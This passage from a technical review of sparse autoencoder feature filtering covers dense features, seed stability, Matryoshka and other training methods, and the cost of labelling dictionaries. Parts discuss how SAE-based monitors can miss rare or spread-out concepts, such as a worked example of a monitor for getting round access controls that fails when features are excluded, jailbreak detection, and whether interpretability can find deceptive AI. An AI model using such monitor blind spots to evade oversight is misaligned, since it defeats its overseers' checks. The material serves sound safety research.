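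Guo and colleagues explain why activation patterns are a poor guide to the effects of steering a feature or switching it off. These interventions can produce activations that never occur in ordinary text. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature with the strongest statistical link to the task hardly changed the probability, but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

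They estimate effects from the gradient instead, which gives the output's response to a small change in the activation. If g is the gradient at one token, switching off feature i there should change the output by about

−fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

One backward pass through the model gives this gradient estimate for every feature on a prompt. Across four models, the estimate predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases where switching off a feature had any effect. Predictions based on how features vary with the output were right in 17% to 35%. The gradient estimate is reliable only for moderate changes, and it was usually far off when the researchers steered at five times a feature's maximum activation.

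*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores isn't the best approach for steering. Splitting may be part of the reason, since it can leave useful parts of a concept in lower-scoring features.

### An illustrative run

The numbers below are invented to show how the filters add up for a dictionary of 16,384 features:

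| Filter | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Active at least once in 10 million tokens | 1,384 | 15,000 |
| Active on at most 10% of tokens | 300 | 14,700 |
| At least 15 activating passages | 4,700 | 10,000 |
| Explanation score of at least 0.8 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| A match in most SAEs trained with other seeds | 1,500 | 4,500 |

Suppose someone then reads 200 of the remaining 4,500 features, chosen at random, and finds that 180 have a single clear meaning. About 4,050 of the 4,500 should have a single clear meaning, with a margin of error of roughly 190.

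The features that were kept make up about a quarter of the dictionary. Some of the rest may also have a stable meaning, because the first three filters removed 6,384 features before anyone had tested what they mean.

A researcher who wants to steer a model should apply the output filter to the 15,000 live features, not to the last 4,500. In the SAE that Kulkarni and colleagues studied, 57% of the steerable features had below-average interpretability, so a filter on explanations might discard most of them.

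### Ignoring a feature or deleting it

A researcher can ignore an excluded feature when interpreting the model, or delete it so that it no longer contributes to the reconstruction. In the example from the first section, the code (0.6, 0.8, 1) rebuilds the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly. If the third feature has no clear meaning, a researcher can leave it out of the explanation without changing the reconstruction. Deleting it changes the reconstruction to (0.6, 0.8), half the original activation. In a TopK SAE, deletion also frees a place for another feature, so the rest of the code can change.

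*AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in language models, filters features out of its analysis without changing the model under investigation. For each token, its SAE tool takes the 50 most active features and drops those that a language model classes as low-level or syntactic. It also drops tokens whose active features score below 0.4 for coherence. An AI agent then reads what is left.

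Joh and Yu sort documents into topics using all the features of an SAE, but name the topics using only the features that pass their filters. When they also restricted the sorting to features with high explanation scores, the sorting generally got worse, and more so as they raised the cut-off. Features without a reliable description evidently still carried information about the topics.

Steering doesn't require deletion either. Guo and colleagues subtract one feature's contribution from the original activation and leave the rest unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct.

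Kulkarni and colleagues added each feature's interpretability and steerability scores, kept the 30,000 features with the highest totals out of 65,536, and deleted the rest by removing their encoder rows and base vectors. Because they used the sum, a feature that is good for steering can be kept even if nobody can interpret it. The deletion made the reconstruction less accurate. Partly to make up for this, they trained additional features tied to concepts that a user can name.

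## What is lost when features are excluded?

Excluding a feature loses nothing if the feature is noise. Researchers have tested the assumption that excluded features are noise for a few kinds of features, and found it only partly true.

### Dense features

A limit on activation frequency removes dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. They are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, so it was unclear whether they reflect something in the model or are a by-product of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained an SAE, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned hardly any dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the new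 SAE learned dense features again. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features. Density therefore seems to come from the activations, although this doesn't show that each dense feature means something.

Most of the densest features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A feature's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. If the quantity is above its midpoint on half of the tokens and below it on the rest, each feature is active about half the time, and a frequency limit removes both.

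The researchers identified six kinds of dense features:

- Position features track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text.
- Nullspace features lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Switching off some of them changes the entropy of the output, meaning how widely the model spreads its predictions.
- Alphabet features raise or lower the scores of many tokens that begin with the same letter.
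- Meaningful-word features are active mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
- Principal-component features reconstruct the direction in which the activations vary most.
- Context-binding features follow the current topic, whatever it is.

The last kind has no single stable meaning, but the model appears to use it. One pair of these features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Turning up one feature tended to move the model's continuation towards the topic it had followed in that text. A language model then judged which feature's example passages the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judge's answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The researchers couldn't rule out that these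 features have a general meaning too abstract to describe.

More than half of the dense features remained unexplained. The researchers suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features, so a frequency limit probably removes some noise along with the position and entropy signals.

### Important features that don't return

Requiring features to reappear can remove the ones with the largest measured effects. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much worse a model predicted text when they switched each one off. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Across whole dictionaries, however, they found that more important features were slightly more likely to reappear, except at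 the very top of the ranking. This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features matter less on average.

The cause is a few enormous values in the activations, which make certain tokens attract attention from later ones. In the middle layers of the models tested, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction with one feature, or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel out, and it learns a different set with each random seed. Switching off one of these features does damage mainly because the other components no longer cancel out. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

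The excluded features have little meaning individually, but together they rebuild a signal that the model needs. Leaving them out of the ranking worked well. This excluded 1% to 4% of the live features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 then reappeared with other random seeds. Deleting the whole group, however, would remove that signal.

### An audit of excluded features

Joh and Yu name topics using only features with an explanation score of at least 0.8. They checked whether this rule left out anything important in newsgroup posts, scientific abstracts and Reuters news stories. For each topic, they ranked all features active in at least 30 documents, without favouring those with high explanation scores. They then audited every feature that scored below 0.8 but ranked in the top 20 for at least one topic.

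For each of these, they looked for the most similar retained feature among the topic's top 50. Similarity here is the cosine between two features' activations across all documents, and the table gives medians:

| | Newsgroups | Abstracts | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded features audited | 129 | 26 | 334 |
| Similarity to the nearest retained feature | 0.295 | 0.419 | 0.170 |
| Similarity to a random retained feature | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.043 |
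| Flagged as format, register or numeric cues | 5.4% | 3.8% | 70.7% |

Joh and Yu conclude that the excluded features are mostly covered by retained ones or reflect matters such as reporting style. The evidence for coverage is modest. The nearest of several candidates will usually be closer than a random one, even if none is a good substitute, and the Reuters similarities are low. Reuters had almost as many audited features as retained ones (334 against 347).

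Even the retained feature most similar to an excluded one can miss specific content. For the newsgroup topic on Middle East politics, the filter excluded the top-ranked feature, described as "Israeli policy critique with Nazi analogies". Its nearest retained neighbour, with a similarity of 0.650, covers the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and criticism in general, so a researcher studying political rhetoric would miss the Nazi analogies.

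The 70.7% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from keyword rules that flag descriptions containing words such as "earnings", "dividend", "price" and "reporting", even though company earnings are one of the 47 Reuters topics. In another of Joh and Yu's SAEs, the same rules would flag all five of the top retained features for that topic. The rules also flagged an excluded feature described as covering grain trade between the United States and the Soviet Union.

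More fundamentally, the rules rely on descriptions that had already failed the test. The grain-trade description scored only 0.256, so its wording is poor evidence of what the feature responds to. The audit can't show what such features mean, and it skips features active in fewer than 30 documents. Joh and Yu also warn that if the language models are bad at describing certain dialects or culturally specific concepts, the filter will disproportionately remove features related to them.

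### Rare concepts and false reassurance

Filters disproportionately exclude features for rare concepts. Many rare concepts have no feature in the first place, and the features that do exist may activate on too few passages to be kept. This matters for safety because the behaviour a monitor is meant to catch may be rare in the text used to train and test the SAE.

If no feature for a rare concept activates in a filtered dictionary, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the model represents it. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the dictionary has a feature for it, a 50% chance that the feature survives the filters, and a 90% chance that it activates on the test text. The researcher would then see an active feature only 22.5% of the time when the model represents the concept.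 Even assuming no false alarms, seeing none would lower the probability that the model represents the concept only from 50% to 44%. For a common concept, with chances of 95%, 80% and 90%, the probability would fall from 50% to 24%.

A monitor can also fail when its concept is spread over several features. Imagine one for attempts to get round access controls. The first feature passes every filter. The second has too few activating passages, and the third is active on too many tokens, so the researcher excludes both. The monitor raises an alarm when the total strength is at least 3:

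| What the model does | Feature 1 (retained) | Feature 2 (excluded) | Feature 3 (excluded) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a file's permissions | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Uses someone else's login | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tries a little of both | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Explains how permissions work | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

With all three features, the monitor catches all three attempts and does not flag the harmless explanation, but with only the first feature it catches just one attempt. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 catches the mixed attempt too but also causes a false alarm, and no threshold above zero catches the borrowed login. If 90% of the attempts in a test set involve file permissions, the reduced monitor will still detect 90% of the attempts and look reliable.

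Real concepts can be spread across many features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests with SAE features from Gemma 2 9B. No single feature was enough to fit even the training examples. About 20 features could fit them, but did clearly worse on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. A linear probe on the original activations was nearly perfect on both the training examples and the new datasets.

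A probe on the SAE's full reconstruction was also significantly worse on the new data, so some of the relevant information was missing before anyone excluded a feature. The researchers couldn't tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay from 2025, asks whether someone must understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out a mechanism for deception. One reader suggested running only the part that people understand. With an SAE, that would mean passing on only the contributions of retained features. An objection in another comment was that the exact strengths of those features could still carry information that their descriptions miss. Performance would also drop sharply at present, since even OpenAI's full reconstruction of a single layer made GPT-4's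 predictions much worse.

### Reporting what was excluded

Reporting figures only for retained features makes a dictionary look better than it is. In the SAE that Joh and Yu used to interpret the Reuters topics, every retained feature scores at least 0.8, but these 347 features make up only 4% of the 8,192 in the dictionary. Joh and Yu publish the counts, so readers can calculate this percentage.

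The share of features that pass doesn't measure usefulness. For the newsgroup posts, allowing 32 active features per document instead of 8 cut the number that passed from 721 to 282 out of 2,048, but it raised the accuracy of the topics, measured by F1, from 0.56 to 0.66.

A plain average over all features can also mislead, as Zhang and Wang objected, so Smith and colleagues explored weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active. If 99 features each score 0.9 and are active on 0.1% of tokens, and one feature scores 0.2 and is active on 50% of tokens, the plain average is 0.89 but the weighted average is 0.32.

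Reconstruction figures have a similar weakness when one direction accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but fail to explain 33% of the variance outside that direction.

Some papers disclose how they selected the features they show. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), which uses a relative of the SAE, states that its showcased examples are cherry-picked and took about an hour to choose. For comparison, it also shows the first four features in the dictionary, one of which combines words such as "global" and "international" with words such as "believe" and "feel".

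Jedryszek and Crook report that they first compared the protein features that reappear most and least often, matched for activation frequency, and found no difference in interpretability. They later concentrated on less frequently active features, where a preliminary measure had shown the strongest link between reappearance and interpretability. Their finding that features which reappear are easier to interpret may therefore not hold for the rest of the dictionary.

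A paper that excludes features should disclose:

- the size of the dictionary and the number of features left after each filter
- every threshold, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results
- the main results with and without the filters
- scores for a random sample of excluded features, as well as for the retained ones
- average scores both with and without weighting by activation frequency
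- how much of the reconstruction the retained features supply, including outside any dominant direction
- how the researchers chose their examples, with some unselected ones alongside

### When exclusion does little harm

Excluding features matters much less when the aim is to find some useful ones rather than account for everything. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish acting on a known concept, as in detection or steering, from discovering an unknown one. Unreliable features directly harm detection and steering, but in discovery a feature only has to suggest an idea that researchers can then check without relying on the feature.

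For example, researchers can look for features that predict which news headlines attract readers. If one appears to represent protests, they can label the headlines that mention protests and test whether those attract more readers. This test doesn't depend on the SAE, so it can show that the description is wrong, and it works even if the feature missed some of the headlines. Smith and colleagues had poor results with detection, but they used SAE features in this way to find accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. They think they could probably have found these without an SAE, given more time.

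Filtering is defensible for discovery because findings can be checked afterwards, but these checks catch only false discoveries, not missed ones. An auditor who finds a sign of hidden behaviour can confirm it by testing the model, even if some features were filtered out. If the auditor finds nothing, they have no candidate to test, and the behaviour may belong to an excluded feature.

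## Can better training give more features a single meaning?

Filters remove unreliable features only after training has produced them. Changing the training could prevent some of them from forming, and researchers have proposed changes for most of the failures described so far. Many of these changes slightly reduce accuracy or require more compute.

### Nested dictionaries against absorption

Absorption lowers the loss because a specific feature can take over a general feature's part of the reconstruction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, discourage this by making the first part of the dictionary work on its own. They named the design after Russian nesting dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536.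 The loss adds up the errors of these nested dictionaries:

L = Σ ‖x − (b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)‖²

where the sum runs over m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A BatchTopK rule sets the sparsity, and a small extra term discourages dead features.

The "lion" example shows why this works. The activation on "lion" is **a** + **b**, where **a** stands for "starts with L". Suppose the smaller of two nested dictionaries contains the L feature but not the "lion" feature. If both features are active on "lion", the smaller dictionary reconstructs **a** and has an error of 1. After absorption, the L feature is inactive on "lion", so the smaller dictionary reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly in both cases. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the reconstruction loss on every "lion" token, but adds nothing in an ordinary SAE.

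Bussmann and colleagues compared the design with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, using the first-letter tests described earlier. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, their results on most tests held steady or improved, while other designs often got worse.

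The group also studied a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general female-word feature that still activated on "Lily".

The Matryoshka SAEs' features weren't noticeably easier to describe, however. GPT-4o-mini wrote and tested descriptions of 1,000 features, and the Matryoshka SAEs scored about the same as the BatchTopK ones. The test gave GPT-4o-mini no obvious sign of which design a feature came from, so the comparison was close to blinded. The result makes sense, because a general feature that misses some cases is still coherent. Bussmann and colleagues left human ratings to future work.

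Nesting may also bring back hedging, because hedging is worst in small dictionaries and the smallest nested dictionary has only 2,048 features. Zhang points out that even if the smallest dictionary has just one feature, that feature won't necessarily match the general concept, because the average activation also contains specific concepts. Proving a match requires an extra assumption about the data or the training.

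Even with that assumption, nesting can make specific features disappear at a lower λ. Once the general feature is in place, activating a specific one adds λ to the loss and removes α² of error, where α is again the size of what distinguishes the specific concept. Specific features therefore reduce the loss only if λ is below α². In the earlier example with two active members and α = 0.5, nesting lowers the limit on λ from 0.5 to 0.25.

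*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that nesting doesn't fully solve the problems of SAEs, and looks for ways to reduce the remaining redundancy.

### A penalty on combinations

Leask and colleagues used a second SAE, the meta-SAE, to show that many base vectors are approximately sums of a few others. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two SAEs together and penalises the main one for every base vector that the meta-SAE can rebuild easily. The penalty for feature i is

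pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

where d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the base vector dᵢ, and σ² controls how fast the penalty falls as the error grows. A perfectly rebuilt vector has a penalty of 1. With σ² = 1, the penalty is 0.61 for a squared error of 0.5 and 0.37 for a squared error of 1, which is what a vector of length one gets if the meta-SAE rebuilds none of it. The main SAE's loss includes the average penalty multiplied by a weight, λ₂.

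Training alternates between the two:

1. The main SAE trains for ten steps while the meta-SAE stays fixed.
2. The meta-SAE trains for five steps on the new base vectors.

Levinson tested this on GPT-2 large, using an SAE with 20,480 features and a meta-SAE that compressed them into 1,800. The best setting, λ₂ = 0.3, raised the average explanation score from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect score is 1. When Levinson paired features from the SAEs trained with and without the penalty, the feature trained with it scored higher in 51.6% of pairs. The improvement is statistically clear but very small. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, and the damage to the model's predictions grew from 2.5% to 3.1% of its normal loss.

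Levinson also reports a 7.5% fall in the average absolute correlation between features' activity. That figure depends on the comparison SAE, which averaged 0.00227. The fall is only about 2% compared with four other SAEs trained without the penalty, which averaged about 0.00215. A stronger penalty (λ₂ = 1) increased the correlations and raised the reconstruction error by 13% to 20%.

For example, without the penalty, one feature was active on the word "too" in both "too hot" and "me too". With the penalty, the SAE had a separate feature for each sense. But the mixed feature had the highest explanation score, 0.727, compared with 0.681 for the new "too hot" feature and 0.174 for the "me too" feature. It scored highest even though its description mentions only excess and leaves out the other meaning. This example shows, in a real dictionary, the problem that Zhang and Wang illustrated with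 Socrates and Los Angeles.

The separation is also incomplete. The old feature's activity has a correlation of 0.71 with the new "too hot" feature and 0.80 with the new "me too" feature. These figures imply a correlation of at least 0.14 between the two new features, which would be impossible if they were never active on the same token. In Gemma 2 9B, the same calculation gives a correlation of at least 0.32 between the features for baked cookies and browser cookies, although Levinson describes that split as clean.

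### Tying features to the data

Archetypal SAEs are an attempt to make features return when training is repeated. An ordinary SAE can place its base vectors anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build each one from a fixed set of points c₁ to cᵣ, which are the centres of clusters in the activations:

dᵢ = wᵢ₁c₁ + wᵢ₂c₂ + … + wᵢᵣcᵣ + uᵢ

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1, so the first part is a weighted average of cluster centres. The vector uᵢ is a correction of limited length. Training adjusts the weights and the correction.

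On the image model DINOv2, base vectors from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.927 after the best pairing, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs. Explained variance was almost the same, at 89.3% and 89.5%.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced this agreement to the starting point. Every run used the same cluster centres and began with one base vector on each of them, so the dictionaries were identical before training started. They then trained an ordinary TopK SAE from the same cluster centres, without any constraint. Distance in this table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between two runs, so lower is more stable:

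| Training method | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, started from the cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

In Brzozowski and Chung's tests on Pythia-160M, ordinary TopK SAEs, which are unconstrained, agreed better between runs than archetypal SAEs and were also more accurate. Archetypal SAEs with different random starts became more alike during training, but more slowly than TopK SAEs did. After 50 million tokens, the average distance to the nearest base vector was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK.

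They also found that the cluster centres in Pythia-160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with one another, which fell to almost zero once they subtracted the average activation. Without that step, any method that keeps its base vectors near the average activation will look more stable than it is.

The experiments are small, using one layer of one language model and images from a single class, rabbits. They are still strong evidence against the stability claim, because the comparison with a shared starting point isolates the effect of the constraint. They don't test the method's other results. For example, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether some feature detected each object. Archetypal SAEs averaged about 95% accuracy and TopK SAEs about 82%. On text, however, Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get archetypal SAEs to reconstruct activations competitively.

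### Putting features in order

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends nesting from five dictionaries to one for every length. Each training step of its ordered SAE draws a random length ℓ and measures the reconstruction from the first ℓ features alone. Early features take part in nearly every reconstruction, which should push the most useful features to the front.

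They prove that this recovers the true features in order of frequency, provided that the data already determine a unique dictionary apart from the order. The theorem therefore adds only the order, which the matching methods used to compare seeds ignore. It doesn't help with cases such as the three rotated vectors in a plane, where the vectors themselves differ.

In simulations with 100 concepts in 80 dimensions, the base vectors learned by ordered SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE and about 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs. The results on Gemma 2 2B were less clear. Ordered SAEs had a more consistent feature order between seeds than Matryoshka SAEs, and their early features were more stable. The stability advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of the 4,096 features, and across the whole dictionary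 the ordered SAEs were less stable. Their reconstruction was also slightly worse.

### Combining many seeds

If each training run finds a somewhat different set of features, researchers can combine several runs. The simplest ensemble puts the features from every SAE into one large dictionary. Eight SAEs with 16,384 features each would give a dictionary of 131,072 features. Many would be near copies, because about half of the features found in GPT-2 appear with almost every random seed.

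Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of normal size instead:

1. They trained SAEs from different seeds and went through all their features one by one, dropping any whose base vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one already kept.
2. For each remaining feature, they calculated the share of the SAEs in which it reappears.
3. They used the 16,384 most reproducible features as the starting point for a new SAE.
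4. They trained the new SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE had far fewer unstable features and nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary built from the least reproducible features did worse than an SAE trained from a random start on the same 2 million tokens. Other ways of improving stability reduced accuracy more. For example, training one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels reduced the share of unstable features from 9.8% to 2.8%, but explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.

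Pooling had mixed effects on other measures. The average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and accuracy at classifying text with a single feature rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Scores fell on two tests of how cleanly switching off features removes a concept, from 0.269 to 0.258 on one and from 0.107 to 0.090 on the other.

The main drawback is the amount of compute required, since each source SAE normally trains on a billion tokens. Using the same compute for one long run doesn't achieve the same result, because the share of unstable features levels off as training continues.

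Pooling mostly leaves out features that don't recur, without explaining why they don't. During the final training, some of the chosen features drifted towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that such directions are useful for reconstruction. Selecting a dictionary for reproducibility may therefore lose real information, as filtering one after training may.

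### Reviving dead features

Reviving dead features, which never activate, could let them represent concepts that lack a feature. Dead features tend to stay dead because the reconstruction error gives them no useful training signal.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. At several points in training, they looked for features that had stopped activating. For each one, they drew a random activation, favouring activations that the SAE reconstructed badly, and reset the feature's base vector and encoder row to point towards it. OpenAI's extra loss term, described earlier, applies throughout training.

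Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, identified a cause of dead features that can be addressed before training starts. The output of an attention layer has an effective rank of only about 60% of its dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. An SAE's random starting vectors therefore point partly into directions that the activations hardly use. In a set of public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, layers with a lower effective rank had more dead features.

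Their remedy is to start in the active subspace, the part of the space where the activations vary most:

1. Collect a sample of activations and find the directions in which they vary most.
2. Keep the leading directions and discard the rest.
3. Draw random base vectors and remove the part of each that lies outside the directions kept.
4. Set each encoder row equal to its base vector, then train as usual.

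This adds almost no compute. It left almost no dead features in an autoencoder with about 32,000, but many features still died in one with a million, more than with OpenAI's extra loss term. So Wang and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Standard optimisers carry some momentum from earlier updates, so they keep changing a feature even when it is inactive. Switching to an optimiser that updates only the features in use cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

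The new starting point makes little difference for activations that already fill most of their dimensions. The researchers also haven't established how low-rank activations cause features to die.

*Aligned Training* addresses dead features through the link between a feature's two parts. If an activation is exactly s times a base vector dᵢ, an encoder row eᵢ without an offset gives it the strength s(eᵢ · dᵢ), which is correct only if eᵢ · dᵢ = 1. In ordinary SAEs, this product is close to zero for many features, and those features tend to have lower explanation scores. Aligned training fixes it at 1 by calculating the encoder row as

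eᵢ = zᵢ + (1 − zᵢ · dᵢ)dᵢ

where zᵢ is a vector that training can change freely and dᵢ has length one. In ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features, the share of dead features fell from about 20% to nearly zero. Reconstruction and agreement between seeds improved as well, with no extra loss term or setting to tune. On one test of removing unwanted concepts from Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training was still slightly better at an L0 of 110 or less.

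Keeping a feature alive doesn't ensure it is useful, though. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's extra loss term kept many features alive, but the SAE trained with it reconstructed activations less accurately than other SAEs with the same number of live features.

### Failures that training has reduced or moved

Better training has made the clearest progress on dead features, with little or no downside. Matryoshka SAEs have also greatly reduced absorption, at least for first-letter features, but they are slightly less accurate and take about 50% longer to train. The true improvement could be smaller than the fall in absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, because that rate leaves out partial absorption and increased hedging may offset some of the gain.

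Progress on seed dependence is harder to judge, because several methods make dictionaries agree without making independent runs find the same features. Archetypal SAEs mostly agree because they share the same starting point, and pooling leaves out most of the features on which runs disagree. Aligned training seems more likely to reduce seed dependence itself, since its runs start from different seeds, but so far the evidence comes from two fairly small models.

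Changing the design can also replace one set of missing concepts with another. Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE called SpaDE for concepts that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs handle badly. It found concepts that the other designs missed, but it too depends on its assumptions fitting the model.

It is uncertain whether more features now have a single meaning. Nesting hardly changed average explanation scores, and Levinson's penalty and pooling raised them only slightly. As the "too" example shows, these scores are also a poor measure of whether a feature has a single meaning.

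## Can dictionaries be made interpretable for deployed models?

Most of the experiments described so far used one layer of a small or medium-sized model. To interpret a large deployed model completely, a developer would have to train a dictionary at every layer, find and check the meaning of each feature, and repeat much of the work whenever the model changes.

### Training a dictionary at every layer

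Developers rarely publish the dimensions of their largest models, so this estimate uses a hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers in each activation vector. An ordinary transformer of that shape has about 120 billion weights. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 12 million features in use. A dictionary of that size for the hypothetical model would need an encoder row and a base vector for each feature, or 240 billion weights in total. That is twice as many as the model itself has, and dictionaries for all 100 layers would have 200 times as many.

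The activations used to train a dictionary also take up a lot of space. OpenAI trained its dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens. At two bytes per number, storing the activations for that many tokens takes 800 terabytes for one layer and 80,000 terabytes for all 100 layers. A developer can avoid storing them by running the model again during training, but that takes more compute.

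Dictionaries trained separately for each layer may list the same concept repeatedly. A dictionary that spans several layers can represent the concept once, but is harder to train. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) notes that adding layers increases the compute and memory required, and that input batches grow in proportion to the number of layers.

### The price of a description

A language model can write and score the descriptions. Published accounts tend to give the total cost rather than the number of tokens per feature, so the token count here is an assumption. Suppose the explainer and the judge together read 10,000 tokens for each feature and write 500. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). One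 feature then costs

10,000 × $0.000008 + 500 × $0.00004 = $0.08 + $0.02 = $0.10

That is $100,000 per million features. If the model reasons at length and writes 5,000 tokens per feature, the cost rises to $280,000. The other rows in this table convert costs mentioned earlier to the same unit:

| Method | Cost per million features |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI's yes-or-no tasks | $870 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, with the assumed token count | $100,000 |
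| Simulation, as EleutherAI estimated it | $133,000 |
| Jedryszek and Crook's intruder test | $204,000 |

The hypothetical model's 100 dictionaries would contain 1.2 billion features. Labelling them all would cost about $1 million with the cheapest method and $120 million with Fable 5.2. A large developer could afford either, but it couldn't have people check every label, because at two minutes per feature that would take 40 million hours, or a year's work for about 20,000 people.

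These prices cover a description and a score, but a feature with two unrelated meanings can still get a high score. Some further tests would add little to the cost. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test needs ten new snippets per feature, which would cost about one more cent to write at 30 tokens each. Checking whether features reappear across seeds would cost far more, because each extra seed means training all 100 dictionaries again.

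### Open dictionaries

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, one of the largest open collections of SAEs and transcoders. It covers every layer and sublayer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google trained the dictionaries with a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends using those with about 262,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60 to find features connected with a model's behaviour. That L0 is well below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated to be correct for two other small models. If their estimate carries over to Gemma 3, many of the recommended features may mix concepts.

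Dictionaries of 262,000 features at each of the 48 layers of Gemma 3 12B would contain 12.6 million features in total. Labelling these at 10 cents each would cost about $1.3 million.

On its page about the collection, Google DeepMind describes a feature as essentially a detector for a specific concept. The tests described earlier support this for only some features. Neuronpedia lets anyone browse the features of Gemma 3 12B and search their explanations, but nobody seems to have published how many of those explanations have passed a test. The untested ones warrant caution because Neuronpedia's default descriptions of other dictionaries did so poorly in He and colleagues' test.

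### When the model changes

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and announced Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. Feature descriptions checked on Mythos 5.1 might not hold for Mythos 5.2.

A new version of a model doesn't necessarily require a new dictionary. To get dictionaries suited to Gemma 2's chat model, Smith and colleagues tried both training new ones on conversations and fine-tuning existing ones. The two approaches detected harmful requests about equally well. The existing dictionary could even come from the base model, the version before chat training, and fine-tuning one of these gave slightly better explanation scores.

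Fine-tuning updates the dictionary but doesn't check whether its feature descriptions are still accurate. A developer could test 1,000 randomly chosen descriptions on the new version for about $100. If 90% were still accurate, the share for the whole dictionary would probably be within two percentage points of 90%. The developer would have to test every description to find all the wrong ones, but someone who relies on only 50 features can retest just those after every update.

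### Monitoring with a few features

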